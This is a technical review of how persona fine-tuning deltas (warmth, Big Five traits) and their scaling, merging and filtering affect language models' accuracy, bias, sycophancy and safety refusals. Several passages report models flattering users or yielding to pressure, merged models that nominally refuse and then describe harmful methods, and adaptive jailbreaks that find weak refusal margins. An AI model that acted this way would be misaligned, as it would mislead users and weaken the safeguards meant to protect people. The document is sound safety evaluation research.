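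However, a cold manner is not neutral. Llama-70B's score rose 7 points after training on replies with the friendliness removed. Those replies can't have taught it that many new facts, so directness itself probably raised the score. Qwen's score stayed flat, but the same benefit could have hidden a loss from the training.

The warm prompt can make Qwen less accurate without any change to its weights. But warmth doesn't always reduce accuracy. Llama-70B answered plain questions better with the prompt than without it, and the prompt clearly lowered its accuracy only when a false belief came with sadness or anger.

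### A neutral control

The missing control is a model tuned on the original ShareGPT replies, with no change of tone. *Persona Cartography* found that even an adapter meant to be neutral changed how often Llama apologised, so tuning on the original replies could well introduce errors too. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) trained this control on a rebuilt set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. Each cell in the table shows the change in points after tuning on the original replies, followed by the change after tuning on warm ones. BeaverTails measures the share of safe responses.

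| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| MedQA | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |
| BeaverTails | +3, −2 | −6, −4 | −1, −4 |

Training on the original replies lowered scores on the three factual tests by an average of 6.3 points, and training on the warm replies lowered them by 5.9. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops to distribution shift, the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, rather than to warmth.

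This seriously challenges the average effect that Ibrahim and colleagues report, but it doesn't settle the matter. The new training set has almost ten times as many conversations, so it may have changed the weights more and done more general damage. The original replies also came from early versions of ChatGPT, and imitating an older model could lower accuracy by itself. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which may hide the softening that free text allows. Their sycophancy test could barely register a loss, because all three models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before tuning.

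Another of their experiments is less favourable to warmth. They built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, then trained one version of each model on warm replies throughout and another on replies with a tone suited to each task, such as firm for sycophancy and professional for medicine. Warm training barely affected TruthfulQA, where no model lost more than 2 points. But warm training lowered the scores of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek by 23, 9 and 13 points on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. With the tone suited to the task, the changes were −8, +20 and −6. MASK has only 125 items, so each score is uncertain by up to 9 points either way, but all three models did worse with uniform warmth. General damage from fine-tuning probably explains much of the loss on plain questions, while warmth probably adds to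 the loss when the user applies pressure.

Steering experiments, which change a model's internal activations as it runs instead of its weights, offer a little more evidence. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) reports that steering Llama-2-7B-Chat towards warmth barely changed its sycophancy score, which went from 85.0 to 84.5. Steering it away from sycophancy cut its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. The first result is weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because the warmth score rose by only 4.5 points and sycophancy was already high.

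### Testing a warm delta

A developer who judged Qwen's warm delta by MMLU alone would see a gain of 1.2 points. They might then release a model that gives 27 more wrong answers per 100 questions when a sad user states a false belief. GSM8K and AdvBench wouldn't reveal this problem either. A better check would ask the same factual questions in all four wordings, let the model answer in free text, and compare the warm model with both the original and a neutral control adapter.

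Such a check should also measure warmth, because making a model more accurate can make it less kind. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found them often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven of them also failed significantly more often to acknowledge the user's feelings appropriately.

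None of these experiments shows what a warm delta would do at half strength. Ibrahim and colleagues saved checkpoints of their models from half a pass through the data to ten passes, but ran the factual tests only on the two-pass checkpoint. Shi and colleagues tried four prompts of increasing warmth on GPT-4o-mini, and its GSM8K score fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6%, but they varied the instructions rather than the weights. Four of the five warm models in the original study used LoRA adapters, so partial deltas could be tested without new training by repeating the same questions with each adapter at several scales.

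## Training a trait compared with prompting and steering: reasoning and bias tests

A warm prompt made Qwen less accurate without changing its weights, so some of the harm from a persona delta may come from the trait rather than from training it into the model. Producing the same trait by different methods can help separate the two. If a neurotic model does badly at arithmetic whether a prompt or a delta made it neurotic, the trait is the likely cause, but if it does badly only with the delta, the likely cause is training.

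*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, adapter training and steering for each Big Five trait in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The adapters come from ordinary persona fine-tuning, so their results are evidence about deltas at a scale of 1. The tests cover knowledge, assistant tasks and social bias, but not refusals.

### Three methods and one difference measure

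For prompting, the team showed the model example answers from all five personalities and told it to adopt one of them. For training, they made a rank-64 LoRA adapter per trait from answers that display a high level of it. For steering, which changes a model's activations instead of its weights, they averaged the activations for high-trait answers and for low-trait answers written by GPT-4.1 Mini, then subtracted:

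v = mean(h_high) − mean(h_low)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations during generation pushes the model towards the trait. The paper reports steering results only for Gemma.

Each result is a difference within one method's run:

Δ = score with the trait − baseline score in the same run

Handa and colleagues chose this measure because the baselines differed from run to run. Suppose a model with a trait scores 56% under both prompting and training, but the baselines are 62% and 57%. The two methods look equally harmful from the raw scores, but the within-run differences are −6 and −1 points. Subtracting the baseline removes anything that shifts a whole run, such as a different set of questions. It doesn't remove chance error in the baseline, which all five traits share. If a baseline were five points too high by chance, every trait would seem to lower the score by five points more than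 it does.

The baselines also differ. Prompting is compared with a neutral version of the prompt, which may cancel some of the effect of the prompt format on scores. The description of adapter training mentions no neutral adapter, so the adapter differences presumably include all the effects of fine-tuning, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to adapters.

### MMLU and GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that often take several steps to answer. Each cell below gives the change in points on MMLU, then on GAIA.

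| | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompt | −6, +8 | −7, +9 | −8, +6 | −7, +8 | −7, +8 |
| Gemma, adapter | 0, −4 | −13, −8 | −15, −6 | −9, −4 | +1, −6 |
| Gemma, steering | −14, −6 | −45, −6 | −25, −13 | −3, −8 | −43, −4 |
| Llama, prompt | −1, −2 | −1, −4 | 0, −6 | −2, 0 | −4, 0 |
| Llama, adapter | −1, +2 | −3, 0 | −1, +2 | −2, +4 | +1, +2 |

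The paper's results only weakly support its conclusion that prompting reduces capability little, while adapters give the strongest traits but worsen task performance. The average MMLU loss is 7 points for both methods on Gemma and between 1 and 2 points for both on Llama. On GAIA, adapters look worse than prompts with Gemma but slightly better with Llama.

Training's advantage in trait strength is also narrow. On a scale from 0 to 1, a personality classifier measured an average shift of 0.74 for Gemma's adapters and 0.69 for its prompts. Agreeableness accounts for all of that gap, since training shifted it by 0.97 and prompting by only 0.50. Prompting shifted each of the other four traits slightly more than training did.

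Prompting Gemma with each of five personalities lowered its MMLU score by 6 to 8 points and raised its GAIA score by 6 to 9, which is suspiciously uniform. Perhaps telling the model to adopt any character has this effect, or perhaps both baselines were a little off. The team ran each benchmark once, on only part of the data, and the main results have no confidence intervals. If each run had 500 questions and the model scored about 50%, two independent runs could differ by 6 points by chance. Llama's changes of 1 to 4 points could easily be noise.

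The adapters' score losses vary more, and they don't grow with the size of the trait shift. Gemma's extraversion adapter shifted its trait by 0.78 and didn't lower the MMLU score. The openness adapter shifted its trait by only 0.21, partly because these models already sound open, yet it lowered the score by 9 points. If that loss is real, it probably came from the training, because the model's character hardly changed.

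On Gemma, steering lowered MMLU scores the most, by 26 points on average, even though it doesn't change the model's weights and produced only about half the trait shift of the other methods. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the two largest losses. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so a model that forgot everything would have to start at 70% to lose 45 points. Gemma-2-2B probably started lower, since the newer and larger Gemma 3 4B scored 60.6% in Maiya and colleagues' tests, though Handa and colleagues used only some of MMLU's subjects, which might have been easier. More likely, the steered model often failed to produce a readable answer.

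Weaker steering might have avoided this. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) compares methods more fairly by running each at the strongest setting that doesn't reduce text quality. Handa and colleagues instead offer a composite stability score to help developers choose a method, but this score can favour results that are consistently bad. Its top-ranked combination, steering towards conscientiousness, lowered the MMLU score by 43 points.

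### Social bias

BBQ tests for stereotypes with questions about two people from different social groups. Handa and colleagues used the ambiguous questions, where the text doesn't reveal the answer and the model should say so. The benchmark's standard score for these questions is

s = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a group − 1)

A model that always answers that it can't tell scores 0, and so does one whose errors favour neither group. A positive score means the model's errors follow stereotypes, and a negative score means they contradict them. The table shows the changes.

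| | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, prompt | −2.7 | −0.3 | +7.3 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma, adapter | −9.4 | −6.0 | −14.3 | +22.3 | −12.4 |
| Gemma, steering | +5.1 | −29.7 | −29.7 | −1.9 | +22.1 |
| Llama, prompt | +3.8 | −2.4 | −0.9 | +13.1 | +10.3 |
| Llama, adapter | +4.7 | +16.4 | +8.8 | +6.3 | +8.3 |

On the bias test, adapters do seem to change scores more than prompts do. Ignoring the sign, Gemma's score moved by an average of 12.9 with adapters and 2.7 with prompts, and Llama's by 8.9 and 6.1. But the direction depends more on the model than on the trait. All five adapters raised Llama's score and four of five lowered Gemma's, so we can't conclude that, say, an agreeable delta reduces bias. A lower score isn't necessarily better either, since a model that goes from 0 to −14 has become biased against the stereotype.

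The two values of −29.7 are odd, because different traits shouldn't produce the same change to one decimal place. If both steered models had stopped naming either group, both would score 0, and both changes would equal the negative of the baseline score. That would fit the collapse on MMLU, although a copying error is also possible.

### Prompted and trained traits in BIG5-CHAT

In the earlier BIG5-CHAT study, Li and colleagues compared three ways of giving a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, each trait level: a one-line prompt such as "You are a person with high neuroticism", supervised fine-tuning on the dialogues, and DPO, with the rejected reply showing the opposite level of the same trait. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their mathematics performance and lost some truthfulness, as described in the section on Big Five deltas, while the prompted models did much worse.

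The table shows percentage scores for mathematics (GSM8K and MathQA) and general reasoning (MMLU and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions). The original model scored 59.8% in mathematics and 54.0% in general reasoning.

| | Maths: prompt | Maths: fine-tuned | Maths: DPO | General: prompt | General: fine-tuned | General: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | 54.6 | 64.6 | 60.9 | 50.9 | 53.0 | 47.4 |
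| Low openness | 51.8 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 48.2 |
| High conscientiousness | 53.2 | 64.7 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 53.7 | 43.0 |
| Low conscientiousness | 32.1 | 62.5 | 54.4 | 42.6 | 51.4 | 32.2 |
| High extraversion | 56.6 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.7 | 39.1 |
| Low extraversion | 33.4 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 52.5 | 53.9 | 54.1 |
| High agreeableness | 60.4 | 65.0 | 59.3 | 50.7 | 53.1 | 34.9 |
| Low agreeableness | 55.1 | 58.7 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 49.1 |
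| High neuroticism | 29.1 | 59.4 | 22.1 | 43.6 | 53.5 | 32.9 |
| Low neuroticism | 61.8 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 50.0 | 53.7 | 51.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models reason better with high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion and low neuroticism, and they compare this with findings about people. The neuroticism result is the most convincing, because high neuroticism lowered mathematics scores relative to low neuroticism under all three methods. The evidence on extraversion is weaker. With prompting, the introvert scored 23 points below the extravert on mathematics, contrary to the conclusion, and with fine-tuning the two differed by only half a point.

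They also write that training can improve reasoning. Averaged over five areas, the fine-tuned models scored about 59.6% and the original 54.5%, but almost all the gain comes from two commonsense tests, where scores rose from 53.7% to about 79%. Ten thousand casual replies can't have taught a 70-billion-weight model that much common sense. Prompting also raised the commonsense score, to 69.8% with a prompt for high openness and 69.9% with one for low openness. Since opposite traits produced nearly the same gain, the original model was probably answering in a way that suited the tests badly.

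### Acted and real losses of ability

A persona might lower a score in two ways. In an acted loss, the model could still work out the answer but writes what the character would write, perhaps a panicked guess or an excuse. In a real loss, training has damaged the weights needed for the calculation. A developer may be able to reverse an acted loss with a better prompt, but a real loss calls for a different or smaller delta.

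High neuroticism in BIG5-CHAT shows what the comparison needs. These are the mathematics scores again, arranged by what changed.

| | No trait in the prompt | High neuroticism in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 59.8 | 29.1 |
| After fine-tuning | – | 59.4 |
| After DPO | – | 22.1 |

The prompt alone halved the score without changing any weights. The loss isn't an unavoidable part of being neurotic either, because the prompted and fine-tuned models both scored 5.0 out of 5 for neuroticism on the Big Five Inventory. The DPO result is ambiguous because the prompt also named the trait in that test, which could account for most of the loss. The empty cells matter most for persona deltas, which people will often use without such a prompt.

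DPO's results on TruthfulQA point more clearly to the trait as the cause. The original model scored 58.6%, the high-conscientiousness model 64.6% and the low-conscientiousness model 38.5%. The last two were trained on the same pairs of replies with the preferred and rejected ones swapped, so general damage from the procedure should have lowered both scores. Whether the score rises or falls seems to depend on the trait, as one would expect if the careless character picks careless answers.

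Acting can't explain everything, though. The prompt for high conscientiousness lowered general reasoning from 54.0% to 36.2%, a larger drop than the prompt for low conscientiousness caused. A diligent character has no obvious reason to fail at biology, and the weights hadn't changed. A mismatch between the reply and the scoring seems more likely. In an extreme case of this, Li and colleagues put ten example dialogues in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's prompt, and it followed instructions so poorly that they couldn't extract meaningful answers to the personality questionnaires.

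A score can drop because the model has lost an ability or because it is acting in character. Removing the delta restores the score in both cases, so a more informative test is to keep the delta and either tell the model to answer out of character or compare the probabilities of the answer options instead of reading the reply. If the score recovers, the model still had the ability. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because training may have made the character difficult to drop.

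Prompting the original model with the same trait also helps, as does a control adapter like the one in *Persona Cartography*. Perin and colleagues' evil delta, which lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 17 points, would be a good candidate for all of these tests, because the evil character might be giving wrong answers on purpose or the delta might have damaged the model's arithmetic.

Two steering studies support different conclusions. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) steers personality with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into features that researchers can adjust individually. On a set of social tasks, more extraversion improved teamwork and expression but worsened the handling of details. More neuroticism weakened rule-following and slightly increased creative variety. These losses match the character and involve no training, so they look like role-play rather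 than lost capability. However, some of these skills are close to the definition of the trait, so the test partly measures the trait itself.

*Persona vectors* reports that steering a fine-tuned model away from a trait can lower its MMLU score. A disturbance of the model's normal processing is a more natural explanation than role-play, since it is hard to see what character the model would be acting out when steering only makes it less evil. Preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait during training so that training shifts the weights less toward it, caused little or no loss on MMLU.

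### When training weakens the persona

Comparing the methods' side effects is fair only if the trained model expresses the trait at least as well as the prompted one, and it may not. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct on about 582,000 forum posts and lines of dialogue labeled with Myers-Briggs types, which sort people by four either-or choices such as introvert or extravert. The tuned and untuned models then wrote dialogues for characters whose types the prompt specified, and three judge models tried to identify the types.

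The table shows how often the judges' verdict matched the intended type, averaged over the four choices. Guessing would give about 50%.

| | Untuned | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 69.9% | 58.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen | 66.4% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

Training made the characters harder to recognise. Playing a character from a description is a form of instruction following, so this may itself be a loss of capability, though Krabbe and Shi ran no reasoning or refusal tests. The training data may explain the result, because forum posts differ from conversation and a classifier, not a person, labelled the dialogues. The judges also disagreed a great deal, especially about whether a character was practical or abstract. A stricter test would use human raters and give the tuned and untuned models the same reasoning problems, with and without the character in the prompt.

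## Scaling the delta down: what a smaller dose preserves

The adapters compared above all ran at full strength. If an adapter reduces capability or refusal too much, a developer can add only part of its delta. Most evidence on how much this helps is indirect, because it comes from models tuned on ordinary tasks such as coding and medical advice.

### Averaging a tuned model with its parent

Researchers often describe this step as merging a tuned model with its instruct parent. If λ is the tuned model's share of the average, merging and scaling are the same operation:

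(1 − λ)θ_instruct + λθ_persona = θ_instruct + λ(θ_persona − θ_instruct) = θ_instruct + λδ

λ is the same as the scale α, with values from 0 to 1. An even average of the two models is the instruct model plus half the delta, so a study that tests several weighted averages measures the effect of several scales.

### Four tasks that are not personas

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested such averages on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It. They trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for four tasks, none of them a persona: reasoning, medical advice, writing code and calling software tools. They trained each adapter with three random seeds, then plotted task performance against safety for every λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For their main comparison, they kept the λ with the best task score on validation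 data held back from training, but their results table doesn't list the values they kept.

WildGuard, an open classifier, measured safety by counting the harmful replies to AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The table shows Llama's results for the original instruct model, the fully tuned model and the average of the two, in that order. All figures are percentages except the medical and tool scores, which measure similarity to a reference reply on a scale from 0 to 100.

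| | Task score | Harmful replies, AdvBench | Harmful replies, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 / 67.8 / 69.2 | 0.00 / 4.25 / 0.64 | 1.22 / 12.41 / 6.38 |
| Medical advice | 52.4 / 57.1 / 57.4 | 0.00 / 30.06 / 0.32 | 1.22 / 38.85 / 4.06 |
| Code | 71.6 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 0.00 / 2.25 / 0.71 | 1.22 / 11.67 / 4.27 |
| Tool use | 89.8 / 89.9 / 92.7 | 0.00 / 0.83 / 0.77 | 1.22 / 3.45 / 2.44 |

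The medical adapter did by far the most damage to Llama's safety, and averaging removed nearly all of that damage. The medical task is also the closest of the four to a persona, because the model trained on real conversations between patients and doctors under a system prompt that begins "If you are a doctor". Li and colleagues had found that a similar role line in medical training data made Llama less safe, especially against jailbreaks.

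Across all three models, averaging lowered the share of harmful replies in 21 of 24 comparisons and raised it in two, both involving tool use. The recovery was often incomplete. Reasoning training raised Qwen's share of harmful replies on HEx-PHI from 9.09% to 17.88%, and averaging lowered it only to 12.32%. Gemma's share never exceeded 6% after ordinary tuning, which left little room for improvement.

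Averaging also restored some capability. On IFEval, which checks whether replies obey explicit instructions such as a minimum length, Llama lost accuracy after tuning, most of all on the reasoning and medical tasks. The averaged models scored close to the original. Farn and colleagues repeated the safety tests on other sizes of Qwen and Gemma and found no consistent link between model size and loss of safety. Smaller Qwen models lost more safety, but so did the larger Gemma model. Averaging helped at every size they tested.

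More surprisingly, the averaged models beat the fully tuned ones on the task itself in 9 of 12 cases. Training may have moved the weights past the best point for the task, so moving them partway back helped. I wouldn't expect scaling down to improve a persona in the same way, because Sun and colleagues found that trait scores kept rising with scale until they approached the limits of the questionnaire. Halving a persona delta will probably weaken the persona, though perhaps by less than half.

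Farn and colleagues ran no jailbreaks and no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. WildGuard's count also measures harmful content, not refusals.

### Mixing the models before and after alignment

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) used the same arithmetic to mix a pre-trained model with its instruct version, so their delta contains all of post-training.

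The main interest was calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that is 90% sure of answers it gets right 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.5. Post-training made every model tested far more overconfident. On GPQA, the Gemma 3 models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

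The next table gives their results for Gemma-3-12B. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and the MATH column covers only the hardest problems in a competition mathematics dataset.

| λ | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 42.35 | 0.024 | 19.41 | 16.31 |
| 0.4 | 44.25 | 0.219 | 40.67 | 38.75 |
| 0.7 | 43.22 | 0.352 | 55.45 | 48.49 |
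| 0.9 | 41.43 | 0.430 | 76.16 | 55.06 |
| 1 (instruct) | 39.82 | 0.533 | 77.08 | 55.82 |

At λ = 0.4, the mixture scored higher than either parent on knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and was less than half as overconfident as the instruct model. Hu and colleagues found similar gains in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, and larger gains in larger Gemma models. Their suggestion of λ = 0.5 as a simple default across benchmarks seems poor for a chat model, because Gemma-3-12B scored only 47.50% on IFEval at that setting. A λ of 0.9 looks much safer, since knowledge and calibration improved slightly and the IFEval score fell by about 1 point.

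A smaller delta may not make the model's behavior safer. Hu and colleagues also tested on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech, and Gemma-3-12B's score fell from 86.4 at λ = 1 to 58.2 at λ = 0.9. Scores for hazardous knowledge stayed stable, and no mixture was less safe than the pre-trained model. They caution that mixing could weaken a model's refusals and that users need to test for this.

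This study is only an analogy for persona deltas, because reducing λ removes safety training, whereas scaling down a persona delta moves the model back towards its fully safety-trained parent. The study still shows that a point on the line between two models can be better than both on some tests and much worse than one of them on others. It is also directly relevant to the partly post-trained Llamas to which Baines and colleagues added trait adapters, since those models lie on this kind of line.

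### Why capability and refusal may fall at different rates

A model's loss on a task measures how badly it predicts the right answers. For small changes to the weights, a standard approximation gives the loss after adding a delta:

L(θ_instruct + αδ) ≈ L(θ_instruct) + αgᵀδ + ½α²δᵀHδ

Here g is the slope of the loss at the instruct model, and H is its curvature, a matrix that describes how the slope changes in each direction. At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, so the only extra loss is ½α²δᵀHδ. Halving the delta then cuts the damage to capability to a quarter. An instruct model won't be at the exact minimum for every skill, but training on mathematics and instructions should bring it fairly close for those.

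Another experiment by Hu and colleagues allows a rough check. They added more than the full post-training delta to Gemma-3-12B's pre-trained weights, which moved the model past its instruct version. The table compares the drop in its MATH score, in points, with a quadratic curve set to match the measured drop at an excess of 0.5.

| Excess over the full delta | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
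|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured fall | 0.8 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 21.9 | 34.5 | 45.5 | 55.2 |
| 87.6 × excess² | 0.9 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 21.9 | 31.5 | 42.9 | 87.6 |

The formula fits well up to a scale of 0.7. By 1.0 the model solves almost nothing, so its score can barely drop further. The close match is partly luck, because the formula describes loss rather than the accuracy shown in the table. Other directions will have different curvatures. For instance, a single Big Five delta left instruction following almost unchanged up to a scale of 2.

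The quadratic approximation can fail completely for large changes. Subtracting Perin and colleagues' three deltas together lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 44 points. Subtracting them separately lowered it by 1.2, 1.5 and 0.4 points. If losses were quadratic and the scales stayed the same, the combined loss would be at most (√1.2 + √1.5 + √0.4)², or about 9 points. Noise in the separate losses can't explain the gap, because even if each had really been 3 points larger, the maximum would be about 36.

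Refusal may respond differently even at small α. Suppose each harmful request has a refusal margin, which is positive when the model is more likely to refuse and negative when it is more likely to help. Safety training raises the margin until the model refuses reliably, and after that there is little pressure to raise it further. The margin is therefore not at a peak, and a delta can lower it in proportion to α (a first-order effect). The refusal rate may hardly change at first, then drop quickly once the margin is close to zero.

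An invented example shows the shape. Let the margin be m − 2α, and let a logistic function turn it into a refusal rate:

refusal rate = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − 2α))

| Starting margin m | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. With a starting margin of 3, half the delta causes about a third of the drop in refusals seen at full strength, somewhat more than the quarter a quadratic would give. With a starting margin of 1, it causes half. The delta lowers the margin equally in all three rows, but with a starting margin of 6, a test would barely detect the effect below a scale of 2. A jailbreak lowers the starting margin, so the same model could behave like the top row on blunt requests and like the bottom row on disguised ones.

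Farn and colleagues' medical results rule out a simple quadratic for harmful replies. If Llama's rate of harmful replies had grown with λ², the averaged models' AdvBench result would imply a λ of about 0.10 and their HEx-PHI result a λ of about 0.27, but the same models produced both. A logistic curve could fit both results, because we can't tell from a starting rate of 0.00% on AdvBench how large the original margin was.

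The ToxiGen result is harder to fit because Gemma lost 28 points over one tenth of the line, while the invented curve never falls more than 5 points over any tenth. ToxiGen doesn't test refusals, and some of the drop may come from a change in how the mixed model answers the questions. Still, a developer who measured only the two ends of the line would have missed how early the drop comes.

### Choosing the scale with safety data

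Farn and colleagues' choice of λ shows what can go wrong without a safety test. They tried both plain averaging and SLERP, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. For Llama's medical adapter, the SLERP merge scored 57.9 on the task and the plain average scored 57.4, but the SLERP merge gave harmful replies to 24.26% of HEx-PHI prompts, compared with 4.06% for the average.

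SLERP's lower safety score is probably due to validation picking a larger λ for it, not to the arc itself. When Hu and colleagues compared arcs and straight lines on Gemma-3-12B, its scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks never differed by more than 0.3 points at the same λ. If so, the larger λ raised the task score by half a point and lowered safety by 20 points, a loss that someone choosing by task score alone would not have seen.

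In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods pass on a model's misalignment to the merged model along with its expertise. To address this, they generated synthetic safety data and domain data and used both when merging, treating alignment as another skill to maximise.

A single persona delta has only one scale to set, so trying ten values is easy and an optimiser adds little. Five trait deltas with ten possible scales each have 100,000 combinations, so an automatic search guided by safety data would be very useful.

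A developer can also leave the persona alone and add safety back. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024) tested this without personas, by merging a model trained only on safety data into a general one. Giving the safety model a weight of 0.3 reduced harm more than training on a mixture with 15% safety data. Larger weights reduced harm further but lowered general performance. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) also found that interpolating between domain and alignment deltas made specialist models safer while preserving their usefulness.

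*AlignMerge* (2025) sets a budget for alignment during the merge. For a persona, this seems better than adding the trait score and the safety score together, because a large gain in charm can offset a large loss of refusals in the sum. In some of the paper's examples, merged models nominally refuse a harmful request and then describe at length what people typically do in such situations. A search for refusal phrases would miss this failure.

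*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) criticises Hammoud and colleagues for judging safety on fixed prompts and instead measures how well merged models withstand adaptive jailbreaks, which an attacker keeps adjusting to the model. Such an attacker looks for the wording with the smallest refusal margin. A delta scale that passes on AdvBench's fixed prompts may therefore be too large for a model that will face such attacks.

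### A procedure for picking the scale

No study described here has tested the following procedure as a whole on persona deltas, but each step answers a problem in the evidence.

1. Set the trait target and the largest acceptable costs before seeing any results. The target might be 80% of the trait shift at full strength, as judges rate it in free-text replies.
2. Add the delta to the instruct model at every scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Do the same with a control adapter.
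3. At each scale, measure refusal on plain and disguised harmful requests, over-refusal on harmless look-alikes, and capability. The capability tests should include written-out arithmetic and factual questions from users with feelings or false beliefs.
4. Take the smallest α that meets the trait target, then confirm on fresh prompts that its costs are within the limits.

Over-refusal needs to be measured separately from safety because a merge that improves safety can make over-refusal worse. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that existing merging methods failed to resolve the conflict between improving safety and reducing over-refusal.

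Suppose a delta reaches 80% of its trait shift at α = 0.6. If capability loss is quadratic in α, the model would lose 36% as much capability as at full strength. With the invented margin of 3 − 2α, it would refuse 86% of harmful requests, compared with 95% without the delta and 73% at full strength. The developer would then have to decide whether a 9-point drop in refusals is acceptable for this persona, which is why the limits belong in the first step.

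The sweep also needs enough prompts to detect small drops in the refusal rate. Treating the two sets of replies as independent, a developer needs about 245 requests at each scale for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 88%, so AdvBench's 520 requests are enough. Detecting a drop from 95% to 93% takes about 2,200 requests at each scale. Comparing the models request by request would reduce both numbers.

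The smallest α does the least damage to capability and refusal only if that damage grows with the scale, and it doesn't always. Baines and colleagues' adapter for higher agreeableness made Llama comply with fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones. A developer using such an adapter may prefer a scale above the minimum, as long as over-refusal stays within its limit. For other deltas, every scale that meets the trait target may violate a limit on refusal or capability. Scaling can't fix such a delta, because it shrinks the useful and harmful parts of the weight change by the same factor.

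## Dropping, trimming or projecting parts of the delta

A filter, unlike scaling, treats some of a delta's entries or directions differently from others, so it could in principle remove the part of a persona delta that weakens refusals and keep the part that carries the trait. DARE and TIES, two widely used filters, pick entries at random or by size and use no information about refusals. Safe LoRA and several newer methods do use it, but nearly all their tests involve ordinary tasks such as arithmetic.

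### DARE and TIES on six numbers

DARE works on one delta at a time. It sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. At p = 0.5, it drops about half the entries and doubles the rest.

TIES merges several deltas. It first trims each delta to the entries with the largest absolute values. For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total among the remaining entries and drops any entry with the other sign. The version in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) then adds up the surviving entries and divides by the number of deltas. The table applies both methods to invented deltas of six numbers, with TIES keeping the largest three.

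| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delta | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| First delta after one DARE draw | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Second delta | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| First delta, trimmed | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Second delta, trimmed | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Chosen sign | + | + | − | | | − |
| TIES merge | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.35 |

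The deltas have opposite signs at weight 3, and TIES drops the 0.3 because −0.5 is larger in magnitude. A single delta has no sign conflicts, so TIES only trims it. Trimming shortens a delta by less than the share of entries it drops, because small entries add little to the length. If the entries followed a bell curve, keeping only the largest 10% would preserve about two thirds of the delta's length.

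### What DARE should do to refusals

The following is a derivation, not an experimental result. DARE replaces an entry δᵢ with δᵢ/(1 − p) if it survives, which happens with probability 1 − p, and with zero otherwise. The average of the new entry is δᵢ, the same as before, but its average square is larger:

(1 − p) × (δᵢ / (1 − p))² = δᵢ² / (1 − p)

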